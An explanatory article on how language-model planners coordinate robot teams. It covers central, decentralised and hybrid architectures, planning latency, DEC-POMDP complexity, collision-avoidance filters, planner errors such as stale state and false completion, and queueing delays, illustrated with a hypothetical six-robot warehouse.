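# How robot teams run by language models fail to coordinate, under central and decentralised control

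## How foundation models direct teams of robots

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that share a job, such as moving stock in a warehouse or searching a damaged building. Engineers have usually written the rules for dividing the work among the robots. In recent years, researchers have also tried using foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. Most of the foundation models used in this field are language models, which take in and produce text. Some are vision-language models, which also take in images.

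The foundation model and its prompt together form a planner, which chooses what a robot or a whole team does next. Under central control, one planner assigns actions to every robot. Under decentralised control, each robot has its own planner, which chooses actions based on that robot's observations and the messages it receives. Hybrid control divides authority between the robots' own planners and either a central planner or a fixed protocol.

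Both central and decentralised control can fail dangerously. One wrong decision by a central planner can misdirect the whole team, while robots that plan separately can duplicate or contradict each other's actions. Under either arrangement, robots can also block one another permanently. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve representative systems and found that physical tests typically used two to eight robots, and none clearly used more than about ten.

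### A warehouse with six robots

An imaginary warehouse with six mobile robots, R1 to R6, will illustrate the failures. The aisle between the storage area and the loading dock is too narrow for two robots to pass each other. The only charger is at the storage end. At the dock, a pallet blocks a fire exit, and two robots must lift together to move it.

R1 is about to carry a box through the aisle to the dock. R2 is at the dock with a nearly empty battery and has to go the other way, to the charger. R3 and R4 are free and close to the pallet. R5 and R6 are in the storage area, waiting for work.

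The layout resembles two test tasks in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023). In the simulated warehouse, robots travel along fixed paths, and two robots in the same place count as a collision. In the lifting task, several robots combine their strength to lift a box, and the planners know the box's size but not its weight.

### From sensor data to motion

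A foundation model in such a system does not usually drive the motors. Several programs stand between the sensors and the model, and several more between the model and the wheels. Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, described the whole chain for a real team of two: a four-legged robot with a camera, and a small robot car without one. A central server plans for both. One decision takes seven steps:

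1. Both robots send their position and motion data to the server, and the four-legged robot adds camera frames. The server discards the data if the timestamps lie too far apart, because an old picture paired with a new position would put obstacles in the wrong place.
2. A vision-language model turns the picture into structured text: a list of objects, each with a label, an outline and a confidence score. A program rejects lists that are incomplete or inconsistent.
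3. Conventional geometry code converts the outlines into areas on the floor and enlarges each obstacle by a safety margin.
4. A language model reads this scene and the state of both robots, and returns one of five labels: proceed, avoid and proceed, replan, hold or stop. It never outputs a speed or a steering angle.
5. For each robot, a checking program calculates all the positions the robot could reach in the next 1.5 seconds. It approves the command only if that region avoids every obstacle, stays inside a safe corridor and does not overlap with the other robot's region.
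6. The server sends the approved command with a timestamp. The robot ignores a command that arrives too late.
7. Controllers on the robot turn the command into motion. They also handle stabilisation and emergency braking.

If any check fails, the robots hold their position or stop.

Many systems have a shorter chain. Chen and colleagues wrote functions that translate the state of the simulation directly into text. The prompt for one robot gives the planner the robot's location, what is nearby and a list of actions the robot can take. The planner has to answer in a fixed format. A rule-based program then checks the format and whether each action is on the robot's list. If the answer fails either check, the program sends the planner a description of the error and requests another answer.

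A check of this kind catches one common fault of language models. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026) point out in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* that a model may call a function the robot does not have, and so try to control a part that does not exist. Such errors are fairly easy to detect because the command fails to run. Strobel and colleagues propose restricting the model to a predefined set of commands.

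A syntax check is much less effective against a bad plan that is correctly formatted. Chen and colleagues gave their planners action lists that included moves that cause collisions, and the planners had to find a safe combination. In the warehouse, "R1 enters the aisle from storage" and "R2 enters the aisle from the dock" are both valid actions, so the check passes a plan that contains both.

### Slow planners and fast controllers

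Dwedar and colleagues budgeted about 1.2 seconds for one pass through their chain, including 750 milliseconds for the vision-language model and 300 milliseconds for the language model. These are design estimates, and the team left measurement to future work.

Measured times for single robots are similar or longer. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) timed nine vision-language models as they chose among candidate paths for a sidewalk robot. *One Agent to Guide Them All* (2026) gives the time per reasoning step over 100 indoor navigation trials. In *IntentNav* (2026), the model ran on a laptop graphics card during 20 real-world episodes.

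The software that moves a robot runs far faster than the software that plans its work. Humanoid's *KinetIQ*, a commercial control system for wheeled and two-legged robots, has one planner for the fleet and one for each robot. Two faster layers sit below the planners and run on top of a motor-level control loop.

| Component | Reported time or rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet planner and robot planner | Seconds to minutes | Humanoid |
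| Vision-language model choosing a path | Median of 1.7 to 22 seconds, depending on the model | Peng and colleagues |
| Language model, one navigation step | Mean of 3.3 seconds (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 5.4 seconds (GPT-5.1) | *One Agent to Guide Them All* |
| Vision-language model on a laptop graphics card | Mean of 1.3 seconds | *IntentNav* |
| Local path planner | 5 to 20 times a second | Peng and colleagues |
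| Learned model that sets targets for arms and body | 10 times a second | Humanoid |
| Whole-body controller | 50 times a second | Humanoid |
| Motor-level control | 1,000 times a second | Humanoid |

Some large models are faster. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that the robot system Helix runs a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model seven to nine times a second. Without writing out any reasoning, the model passes a vector of numbers to a much smaller network that runs 200 times a second.

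While a slow planner works, the robot can stand still or carry on with its last instruction. In *IntentNav*, the robot requests a new waypoint when it is half a metre from the current one. At its average speed it covers that distance in about 1.85 seconds, and a full decision takes about 1.4 seconds, so the new waypoint usually arrives in time. Peng and colleagues instead use a local planner that produces new candidate paths many times a second. Paths that resemble the model's last choice get a bonus, which shrinks as that choice ages.

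Experiments on robot teams often leave out the time a language model takes to answer. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a study of simulated teams that defend a perimeter, the simulation pauses until the model answers. Of the twelve systems that Li and colleagues compared, only two came with a concrete time per decision, 0.5 to 1.8 seconds for one and an average of 19.4 seconds for the other. A real warehouse keeps running during a call. At 1.5 metres a second, R1 travels three metres during a two-second call, which may be enough to take it into the aisle.

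### Four architectures for planning as a team

The basic difference between central and decentralised planning fits into two lines. Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, write it roughly like this for *n* robots:

Central: (p₁, …, pₙ) = F(τ₁, …, τₙ, G, I)

Decentralised: pᵢ = Fᵢ(τᵢ, G, Iᵢ) for each robot i

Here pᵢ is the plan for robot i, τᵢ is its task, G is the map, and I is everything else in the prompt, such as feedback on an earlier plan. The central planner F receives all the tasks at once and returns all the plans. Each robot's own planner Fᵢ receives only that robot's task and returns only its plan, so the team also needs a way to coordinate the separate plans.

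Chen and colleagues used dialogue for that. They compared four architectures, whose names have become common in the field:

| Architecture | Planners | How the plan comes about | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMAS (centralised multi-agent system) | One for the team | The planner writes an action for every robot | The central planner |
| DMAS (decentralised multi-agent system) | One per robot | The planners take turns, and each reads the comments made before its own | Whichever planner ends the dialogue by writing out an action for every robot |
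| HMAS-1 (hybrid) | One central, one per robot | The central planner proposes a plan, and the robots' planners then discuss it as in DMAS | Whichever robot's planner ends the dialogue |
| HMAS-2 (hybrid) | One central, one per robot | The central planner proposes a plan, each robot's planner accepts or rejects its own part, and the central planner revises | The central planner, once all the robots' planners agree |

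In all four, the planners choose only the next action for each robot. The robots carry it out, the new state goes back into the prompts, and planning starts again. In the two hybrids, only the planners of robots due to act join the discussion, which keeps the prompts shorter.

Suppose R1 and R2 both need the aisle. Under CMAS, one planner has to notice the conflict and tell one robot to wait. If it overlooks the conflict, no other planner can catch the mistake. Under DMAS, R1's planner might propose to enter, and R2's planner reads that proposal before making its own. They may agree in one round or keep repeating themselves. HMAS-1 starts the same discussion from an initial plan. Under HMAS-2, the central planner might send both robots in. R2's planner can then reject its part because the robots would collide, and the central planner has to try again. HMAS-2 had the highest success rates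 in these tests and DMAS the lowest.

Decentralised planners can also reconcile their plans without free-text dialogue. In the system of Khatana and colleagues, a shared verifier program predicts each robot's path and checks whether any two robots will come too close. If so, it reports the place and time of the conflict to one of the planners, which plans again while the other robot keeps its route.

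### What can be central and what can be distributed

"Central" and "decentralised" normally describe authority, that is, who may decide what a robot does. Designers make three more choices, and each of them can go either way:

- information: which observations reach which planner;
- model: whether the planners are copies of one model or different models;
- computing service: whether the models run on the robots, on a server in the building or with a cloud provider.

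DMAS divides authority among planners, but Chen and colleagues assumed that every planner has full knowledge of the environment and of every robot's abilities. In each test, the planners also used the same model from the same provider. The tests therefore measured how well planners agree through dialogue, but not how well robots cope when each knows only part of the situation.

*CHORUS* (2026) goes much further in distributing information. Each robot acts on its own observations, and the robots exchange no messages, coordinating only by what they see of their teammates through their cameras. Yet they all use copies of one model, which can run either on the robots or on one shared computer. If the copies run on a shared computer and it stops, every robot's planner stops too, even though no robot takes orders from another.

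A system can combine central and decentralised control. *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as decentralised because each robot's planner picks that robot's actions. But the planners first vote for a leader, which keeps that role for the whole task and proposes how to divide the work. A mistake in that proposal can then reach every robot, much as a central planner's mistake would.

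It is useful to ask about all four when someone calls a system decentralised. A robot with its own planner may still depend on a cloud service, and Li and colleagues note that an outage of that service can interrupt the system entirely. Copies of one model may also share the same faults.

### The formal model

Researchers have a standard mathematical description of a team whose members each know only part of the situation: the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for any number of agents. For *n* robots it has these parts:

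- a set of states S. A state s is the full situation: where all six robots and the pallet are, how full each battery is, and so on;
- a set of actions for each robot. The actions that all robots take in the same time step, (a₁, …, aₙ), form the joint action;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), the chance that state s′ follows state s after that joint action;
- observation probabilities O(o₁, …, oₙ | a₁, …, aₙ, s′), the chance that robot 1 observes o₁, robot 2 observes o₂, and so on;
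- one reward for the whole team, R(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

Each robot follows a local policy δᵢ, a rule that turns the history of its own observations into an action:

aᵢ = δᵢ(oᵢ at step 1, …, oᵢ at step t)

The aim is to find the set of policies (δ₁, …, δₙ) with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

The difficulty is that the policy δᵢ contains neither the state, which determines what happens, nor the other robots' observations. Whether R2 should enter the aisle depends on whether R1 will enter, which depends on what R1 has observed. A single planner that receives every observation can summarise its history as a belief, which here means a set of probabilities over possible states. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that such a compact summary is not generally available to agents that act on local information.

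Bernstein and colleagues proved that decentralised control makes the problem much harder. With two or more agents, finding the best policies is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely need doubly exponential time. The result concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases, so planning for a particular warehouse may still be easy, but we shouldn't expect an efficient general method that always finds the best decentralised plan.

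Yu and colleagues fit messages into the same model by treating sending a message as part of a robot's action and receiving one as part of its observation. A further function, fᵢ, turns the observation into text, and the language model takes the place of the policy δᵢ. The language model writes a plausible next action rather than searching for the best policy, and nothing in the formalism guarantees that the action is good. Real messages take time, leave things out and sometimes do not arrive. If they were instant, complete and took no resources to send, every robot would know what the others know, and the team would face the same problem as a central planner.

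### The collision-avoidance filter

A bad plan does not have to end in a collision. Engineers can put a safety filter between the planner and the motors, which changes or blocks any command that would break a stated rule. For collisions between robots, a common type uses a control barrier function. It calculates one number for each pair of robots:

h = ‖p₁ − p₂‖² − D²

The positions of the two robots are p₁ and p₂, and D is the minimum distance they must keep. So h is the squared distance minus the squared minimum distance. It is positive while the robots are far enough apart, zero when they are exactly D apart and negative when they are too close. The filter allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition:

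dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineer sets. The condition lets the robots approach each other, which lowers h, but the smaller h gets, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, and at zero it can't fall at all. The condition implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so if h is not negative at the start, it never becomes negative.

Suppose that R1 and R2 drive straight at each other, with D = 1 metre and α = 1 per second. At distance d and closing speed c, h falls at a rate of 2dc, so the condition limits c to α(d² − D²)/(2d). At 3 metres apart, the robots may close at up to 1.33 metres a second. At 1.5 metres the limit is 0.42 metres a second, and at 1 metre it is zero.

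When a command would break the condition, the filter searches for the nearest command that does not. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) designed the filter in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*. Their version also accounts for limits on acceleration, because real robots cannot change speed instantly. They tested it in simulation and on four physical robots, and developed a distributed form in which a robot estimates how its neighbours move. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that lets outside users run their own code on its robots. A filter of this kind checks the users' commands before they reach the robots, and ten robots using it swapped places without colliding.

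*A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives two conditions for the guarantee to hold for a whole team: every pair of robots must start at a safe distance, and every pair must satisfy its constraint. In dense traffic, a robot with neighbours on several sides may be able to satisfy the constraint for each neighbour separately but have no single command that satisfies all of them. According to *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026), the guarantee holds only while each robot can still find such a command.

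The filter also protects only against what h measures. Dwedar and colleagues tested their own checking program, which works differently, at the top of a stairwell. There was no obstacle to hit, so a check for obstacles alone would have let the robot drive towards the stairs. A separate rule about where the robot may drive stopped it every time.

The filter also does not help a team make progress. Two robots that stand still have dh/dt = 0, which satisfies the condition for as long as they stay there. If R1 and R2 meet in the middle of the aisle, the filter stops them before they collide but does not get them moving again.

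### What counts as a safety failure

Collisions are the obvious danger, but a team can cause harm without one. Four outcomes count as safety failures:

- a collision, whether with another robot, a person or an object;
- a forbidden action, such as driving into an area that is closed to robots because someone is working there, even if the robot touches nothing;
- a stop in a dangerous place, for example when R1 halts across an escape route;
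- an urgent task left undone, for example when R3 and R4 each wait for the other and the pallet stays in front of the fire exit.

If R5 and R6 both fetch the same box, the warehouse loses a little time. This wasted effort becomes a safety problem if one of them should have been doing something urgent.

Published success rates do not follow this definition. Chen and colleagues counted a run as failed if the prompt grew too long, the planners did not agree in time, the syntax check failed too often, the task took too many steps or the plan led to a collision. Collisions were possible in only two of their four tasks, and in one of those a "collision" meant two boxes on the same spot. A low success rate in these tests therefore does not mean that many runs ended in collisions. In Khatana and colleagues' driving simulation, a run failed as soon as two vehicles came within seven metres of each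 other, even if they never touched.

Stopping also needs care, because whether it is safe in the warehouse depends on where the robot is. R5 can wait in the storage area all day, but if R2 waits in the aisle, it will run out of battery there and block the only route between storage and dock. Dwedar and colleagues treat holding still as the safe response to any failed check, which is reasonable for slow robots in a laboratory but not for R2.

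## Wrong decisions by a central planner

A central planner works from one description of the whole team and its surroundings. If part of that description is false, or the planner draws a wrong conclusion from it, its next instructions can spread the error to every robot.

### What the planner receives and returns

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *COHERENT*, describe a central planner for a team of drones, robot dogs and robot arms. In each round, its prompt contains:

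- the instruction, such as moving an apple from the coffee table to the dining table;
- what each robot can do;
- what each robot observes, written as relations such as ON(apple, coffee table);
- the plans and results of the last five rounds;
- fixed notes about special situations.

The planner returns the name of one robot and a subtask for it. A second language model, used only for that robot, picks a suitable action from a list and reports whether the subtask succeeded, failed or is partly done.

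In tests with GPT-4, COHERENT completed 39 of 40 simulated tasks with its record of earlier rounds and 30 without it. On the 15 tasks that needed all three types of robot, it completed all 15 with the record and 7 without it. The planner relies heavily on this record, so a false one can seriously harm its performance.

In the warehouse, a central planner could go wrong in four ways:

- **A false or stale entry.** The shared state lists the aisle as empty although R1 has just entered it, so the planner sends R2 in.
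- **An impossible assignment.** The planner sends R3 alone to move the pallet, which takes two robots.
- **A conflict within the joint action.** The planner sends R1 and R2 into the aisle from opposite ends in the same time step.
- **A false completion.** The planner records the pallet as moved and gives R3 and R4 other work, while the fire exit stays blocked.

False entries can come from a robot's sensors. RoCo is a system in which robot arms plan by dialogue, and Li and colleagues report that wrong object detections were its main limit on real robots. A central planner that receives the same detections has the same problem.

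### How the problem grows with the team

If each of six robots can take one of five actions, the planner has to choose among 5⁶ = 15,625 joint actions. Each additional robot multiplies that number by five. The number of pairs that could get in each other's way also grows, as n(n − 1)/2 for *n* robots.

Suppose that each assignment is right with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* assignments are right is then 0.98ⁿ:

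| Robots | Joint actions | Pairs of robots | All assignments right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 96% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 15 | 89% |
| 12 | 244 million | 66 | 78% |
| 32 | 2.3 × 10²² | 496 | 52% |

For a team of 32 to do as well as the team of six, each assignment would have to be right 99.6% of the time.

Unless something catches their errors, six separate planners that are each right 98% of the time also produce a fully correct set of actions in only 89% of rounds, so this arithmetic is not an argument against central control.

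A risk particular to central control is that one false belief can make every assignment wrong at once. Suppose a planner directs six robots, and each assignment independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. About 11% of rounds then contain a mistake, which usually affects one robot, and all six go wrong together about once in 16 billion rounds. Suppose instead that the planner makes mistakes only when the shared state is false, which happens in 2% of rounds and misdirects all six robots. Both cases average 0.12 wrong assignments per round, but in the second the whole team is misdirected once every 50 rounds on average.

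### A team that waited while a fork was missing

Yu and colleagues recorded a failure of this kind when they ran COHERENT in simulation to compare it with their own decentralised system. The team was made up of Bob, a fixed robot arm; Alice, a mobile robot with an arm; and Lucy, a drone. They had 30 steps to put a book, a fork and some soap in a tray.

1. By step 9, the planner's progress record listed the book and some toothpaste. The toothpaste was not one of the targets.
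2. By step 19, the soap was in the tray too, and the record listed three objects. Until step 26, the planner kept telling the robots to wait or declaring that all the required items were in place.
3. At step 27, the planner told Bob to pick up the fork. Bob reported that there was no fork among the objects it knew of nearby.
4. In steps 28 and 29, the planner sent Alice and Lucy to search while Bob waited. Alice found nothing on the table she searched, and obstacles repeatedly stopped Lucy.
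5. The run ended at step 30 with the book, the soap and the toothpaste in the tray.

The run received a partial score of 0.333, although two of the three targets were in the tray.

The false entry was in the record for at least ten steps before the team began to idle. By then the record had the right number of objects, so a program that only counted them would have missed the error, but one that compared their names with the list of targets would have found it at once.

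The waiting probably also helped hide the mistake, because COHERENT's robots report on the subtasks they receive, and a robot that has been waiting has no failed subtask to report. Bob reported on the fork only after the planner had asked for the fork.

This was a single run, and Yu and colleagues chose it to illustrate a weakness of a competing system. It shows how a false belief can stop a whole team, but not how often that happens. They also counted how often robots revisited places, which averaged 7.67 times under COHERENT and 3.64 times under their own system. Conflicting actions were rare under both.

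A planner can also misjudge progress by continuing with steps that achieve nothing. Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, tested this with a logic puzzle instead of robots. The planner, a language model, chose which of three helper programs to consult and what to ask. Each helper had only some of the clues, and all of them reasoned correctly. But the planner kept asking similar questions, so only 5 of 31 rounds produced any progress, and the run ended without a solution.

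The same planner solved the puzzle when language models replaced the helper programs. But some of the models' deductions did not follow from the clues they had, so lucky guesses may have contributed to that success. The traces are from single runs, so they are better evidence of the mechanism than of how often it occurs.

### Long prompts

A central prompt has to describe every robot. With GPT-4o, each call to COHERENT's planner used about 6,700 to 7,600 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the system of Yu and colleagues, a call to choose one robot's next action used about 3,500 to 3,900 tokens. Current models accept much longer prompts, so the central prompt fits easily, but it is harder for the model to use every entry correctly.

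Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, measured how accuracy changes as language models process more text items at once. They gave 16 models up to 2,000 simple items at a time and asked for an overall result, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that all the models had classified correctly one at a time. Accuracy fell slightly at about 20 to 100 items and clearly above 200. At 2,000 items, every model gave the right result less than 20% of the time. The number of items had a stronger effect than the length of the prompt.

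A prompt that gives the position, battery level, load and current task of 32 robots has 128 entries, not counting objects. If the results carry over to robots, a team of that size would reduce accuracy somewhat but not drastically. The results also suggest that leaving out irrelevant entries would help more than shortening each one.

Some evidence from a single robot suggests that shorter prompts help. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning for General Purpose Service Robots* (2026) split planning into two model calls, one to classify the instruction and one to write the actions. This cut the context for each call by about 45% and raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. However, each call also had a simpler task, so the shorter context may not explain the whole gain.

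### Assignments and schedules

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IMR-LLM*, tested central planning on 50 simulated factory tasks. The largest had seven robots and 24 operations, such as welding, polishing and moving a part. GPT-4o divided each task into operations and assigned them to robots. Su and colleagues then compared three ways of deciding the order:

| How the system orders the operations | One robot | Up to 3 robots | Up to 7 robots |
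|---|---|---|---|
| The language model writes the full order | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| The language model lists which operations depend on others | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| The language model orders the steps for each workpiece, and a conventional program schedules the rest | 90% | 87% | 68% |

The percentages are success rates. A run counted as a success only if it completed every operation on the best possible schedule, so some failures may have been workable but slow plans.

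The scheduling program represents the operations as points in a graph. An arrow joins two operations on the same workpiece if one must come before the other. An undirected line joins two operations that need the same robot or machine. The program turns each of these lines into an arrow to set which operation goes first, and makes sure that the arrows never form a loop, so the language model does not have to keep track of every conflict over a robot or machine.

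But the program cannot correct a bad assignment. On the hardest tasks, GPT-4o sometimes assigned an operation to a robot that could not reach the workpiece. Even if the schedule puts that operation in the right order, the robot cannot carry it out.

In *FLEET* (2025), a language model rates how well each robot suits each task, and a scheduling program uses the ratings to divide the work. Engineers can inspect the ratings before any robot moves, but the model may still get them wrong.

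### Spatial reasoning

Planners also have to work out where robots will be. Li and colleagues cite tests by Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2024) in which GPT-4 had to find paths for eight agents. It succeeded in 20% of cases on a map with rooms and in 0% of cases in a maze.

Later models have also struggled in simulated spaces. *SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 760 tasks and only a first-person camera view. GPT-5 did best, completing 17.4% of the tasks. On average, the models completed 50.2% of the physical tasks that only involved handling objects, but 4.2% of those that also required moving around. Developers have since released stronger models, and a planner that receives exact positions as text has an easier job than one that must navigate by camera.

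Even good directions are not always enough for agents to complete their tasks. In *SocialGrid* (2026), seven simulated agents had to reach tasks in a building with four rooms. When an assistant program gave them the best path, all eight models tested improved, but only one completed every task.

### What different checks can catch

In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) asked five language models for plans in a fixed format and collected 1,100 answers. Of these, 259 failed automatic checks. A program could not read 34 of the failed answers, and another 81 had the wrong structure. Most of the rest had errors in formation details or in the robots' destinations.

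Tuzov and colleagues also ran plans on 20 simulated robots. Some plans passed the format check but were still wrong. In three of 13 runs, the plan sent an extra robot to a pickup that another robot already had. The robots still finished their tasks in all three runs, so the extra robot probably just made a wasted trip.

In another case, the operator asked for a column, with the robots one behind the other, but the plan put them side by side in a line 4.5 metres wide. The plan was correctly formatted, so the robots formed the line. The path-planning program then rejected their next move because it found no route for a group of that size. It did not detect that the formation was wrong.

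Commands for a single agent can fail in the same way. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) tested a small model, not trained for the task, in a game where agents clean up dirt with a beam. In one example, the agent was facing west and the dirt was to the north, but the model fired without turning, which was a legal action. Across five episodes with seven agents and 150 steps each, the model never turned before firing.

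To catch such errors, a program needs to know what an action requires. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) writes these requirements in a formal planning language. To pick up an object, for example, the robot and the object must be at the same location. A program can check this rule against the shared state before sending the command. But if the shared state records the wrong location for the object, the program may approve an impossible action.

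The different errors therefore need different checks:

| Error | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| Unreadable plan or unknown command | A syntax check |
| Assignment that is beyond a robot's abilities | A list of what each robot can do, or a refusal from the robot |
| Two assignments that conflict | A program that examines the whole joint action |
| Correct format but wrong meaning | A comparison with the original instruction |
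| False or stale entry in the shared state | New sensor data, or a report from a robot at the scene |
| False completion | A comparison of the full list of goals with the observed result |

The final check that all robots have arrived has to use the original list of robots. In one run that Tuzov and colleagues examined, the path-planning program reported that all the robots had arrived, although one had never left its starting position. The program had dropped that robot from the list when it replanned, so its report covered only the remaining robots, not all those in the operator's request. This mistake came from conventional software, so replacing the language model would not have prevented it.

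Robots' reports can also leave out errors that the planner needs to know about. In ten trials on a real service robot, *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning for General Purpose Service Robots* found that most of the remaining problems arose while the robot was carrying out the plan. The planner could not tell when the robot had misidentified an object or lost track of its position, so it might repeat the same failed step. Ten trials are too few to estimate how often this happens.

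A correct plan can also become wrong a few seconds after a program checks it. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that checking plans cannot replace checking individual commands when conditions change. If a person walks into the aisle after the planner has sent R1 there, the safety filter still has to stop R1.

### The case for a central planner

A central planner's view of the whole team lets one error spread, but it also lets the planner find conflicts that separate planners would miss. For example, if R1's planner has no information about R2, it has no reason to reject the shortest route through the aisle. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that a central planner can weigh the needs and abilities of several robots when it decides which should work together.

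*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) measured how much this matters. Nine simulated robots had to cross a 16-by-16 grid with walls. A conventional program scored each plan by adding the robots' travel times and a penalty of 100 for each collision.

In one arrangement, a single language model received information about all nine robots. It changed one route at a time and kept each change that improved the score. In 39 of 40 runs, its final plan took every robot to its goal without a collision.

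In another arrangement, three planners each controlled three robots and had no information about the other six. Only 2 of 20 runs ended safely. On the first of the two maps, all nine robots reached their goals in every run, but each plan contained between one and five collisions, all between robots that belonged to different planners. In many runs, each planner had already found the shortest routes for its own robots, so no change could improve its own score, and the collisions remained.

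However, the three planners could fix this without a central planner. When they received reports of the collisions and the routes of the other robots involved, all 40 runs ended safely, and the routes were slightly better on average than those of the single planner. They still depended on a central program that checked their proposals and decided which to accept. Information about conflicts mattered most, and a central planner is one way to provide it.

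Much of the single planner's success also depended on the scoring program, which rejected its bad suggestions. Its search took nine or ten minutes on average, which may be fine for planning a shift in advance but is too slow when R1 is already at the entrance to the aisle.

Central control also makes errors easier to trace, because each round has one prompt, one answer and one record of the team's progress. Yu and colleagues could trace the missing fork to a single false entry that was already in the record at step 9. If each robot keeps its own record, an engineer has to compare all the records and the messages between robots to find where a mistake began.

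## Delay, overload and lost contact with a central planner

A robot team can fail even when its central planner makes no wrong decisions. The planner's answer may arrive too late to be useful, or not at all, because a link is down, the planner's computer has stopped or the model provider has an outage.

Laboratory tests rarely cover delay, overload or lost contact with a central planner. Benchmarks for teams of language-model agents often leave out how long the models take to answer, and Li and colleagues point out that they commonly assume no message is lost. The best evidence comes from robotaxi fleets, which work differently but also depend on a shared service.

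### From report to order

Suppose R2 is at the dock and asks whether it may enter the aisle. Its report travels to the server and waits until the planner has dealt with earlier requests. The model then reads the report and writes an answer, and the order travels back. When R2 receives the order, the information behind it has this age:

age = time to send the report + wait in the queue + time for the model to answer + time to send the order

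The network usually adds the least delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, investigated the people who help driverless cars from a distance. Most companies that gave an average delay reported 0.1 to 0.3 seconds one way. A language model may take two seconds to answer, and waiting in the queue can add much more.

During that time, the rest of the team keeps moving. If the aisle was empty when R2 sent its report but R1 has entered since, the order "R2, enter the aisle" was right then but is now out of date. A more accurate model would have given the same order from the same report.

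Robots can discard orders that are too old, but only if each order carries the time of the report it was based on. If it carries only the time the server sent it, an order that spent eight seconds in the queue looks recent.

A robot can also compare an order with what its own sensors detect. The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore outdated or dangerous advice. However, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. It is unclear whether that information was outdated or wrong from the start.

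Some tasks allow no delay. Li and colleagues cite a test in which language models planned in rounds for five agents that had to move as a flock. The agents could not match one another's speeds, and the formation collapsed towards its centre.

### How the queue grows

The share of time for which the planner is busy is called its load:

ρ = N × r × s

The planner's load is N × r × s, where N is the number of robots, r is the number of requests each robot sends per second, and s is the number of seconds the planner takes to answer one request. If each robot sends a request every 30 seconds and an answer takes two seconds, six robots produce a load of 6 × 2/30 = 0.4. With 15 robots the load reaches 1, and the planner is busy all the time.

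Long queues form well before that point. If requests arrive at random, answer times also vary at random and the planner handles one request at a time, the standard formula for the mean wait is:

W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ)

| Robots | Load | Mean wait | Mean time to an answer | Distance covered at 1.5 metres a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 1.3 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 5 metres |
| 9 | 0.6 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 7.5 metres |
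| 12 | 0.8 | 8 seconds | 10 seconds | 15 metres |
| 14 | 0.93 | 28 seconds | 30 seconds | 45 metres |
| 15 | 1 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | – |

Doubling the team from six robots to twelve makes the mean wait for an answer six times as long. With twelve robots, about one answer in twenty takes more than 30 seconds.

The waits come from irregular timing. If requests from 12 robots were evenly spaced, one every 2.5 seconds, and each answer took exactly two seconds, no robot would wait for another. If all 12 asked at once, the last would wait 22 seconds before the planner started on its request.

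The formula also assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however long the queue is. That fits requests caused by outside events, such as new deliveries or blocked paths. If each robot instead waits for its answer and then works for an average of 30 seconds before asking again, a longer queue slows the arrival of new requests. The mean time to an answer with 12 robots is then 4.8 seconds instead of 10. But the robots are idle while they wait, and in a team of 30, each would spend at least half its time waiting.

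Discarding stale orders can make an overload worse. Suppose robots discard any order that arrives more than 10 seconds after they request it, then ask again. With 12 robots, 37% of orders would be too late. Repeating those requests raises the load from 0.8 to about 1.1 times what the planner can handle, so even more orders arrive late. To avoid this, the server can delete expired requests before the model processes them and keep only the newest report from each robot.

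### Answering several requests at once

With 12 robots, adding a second copy of the planner cuts the mean wait from 8 seconds to 0.4 seconds if both copies share one queue.

The copies may contradict each other, though. One handles R1's request and the other R2's. Both read that the aisle is empty, and neither has the other's answer, so they let both robots enter. One copy might also pair R3 with R4 to lift the pallet while the other sends R4 to fetch a box.

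A reservation program can prevent the first conflict by reserving the aisle for one robot and refusing the other. It enforces only the rules engineers have written, so it would also need a rule that no robot can have two jobs. Alternatively, one copy can answer all the waiting requests in a single call. This lets it compare the requests, but the prompt gets longer and every robot has to wait for the complete answer.

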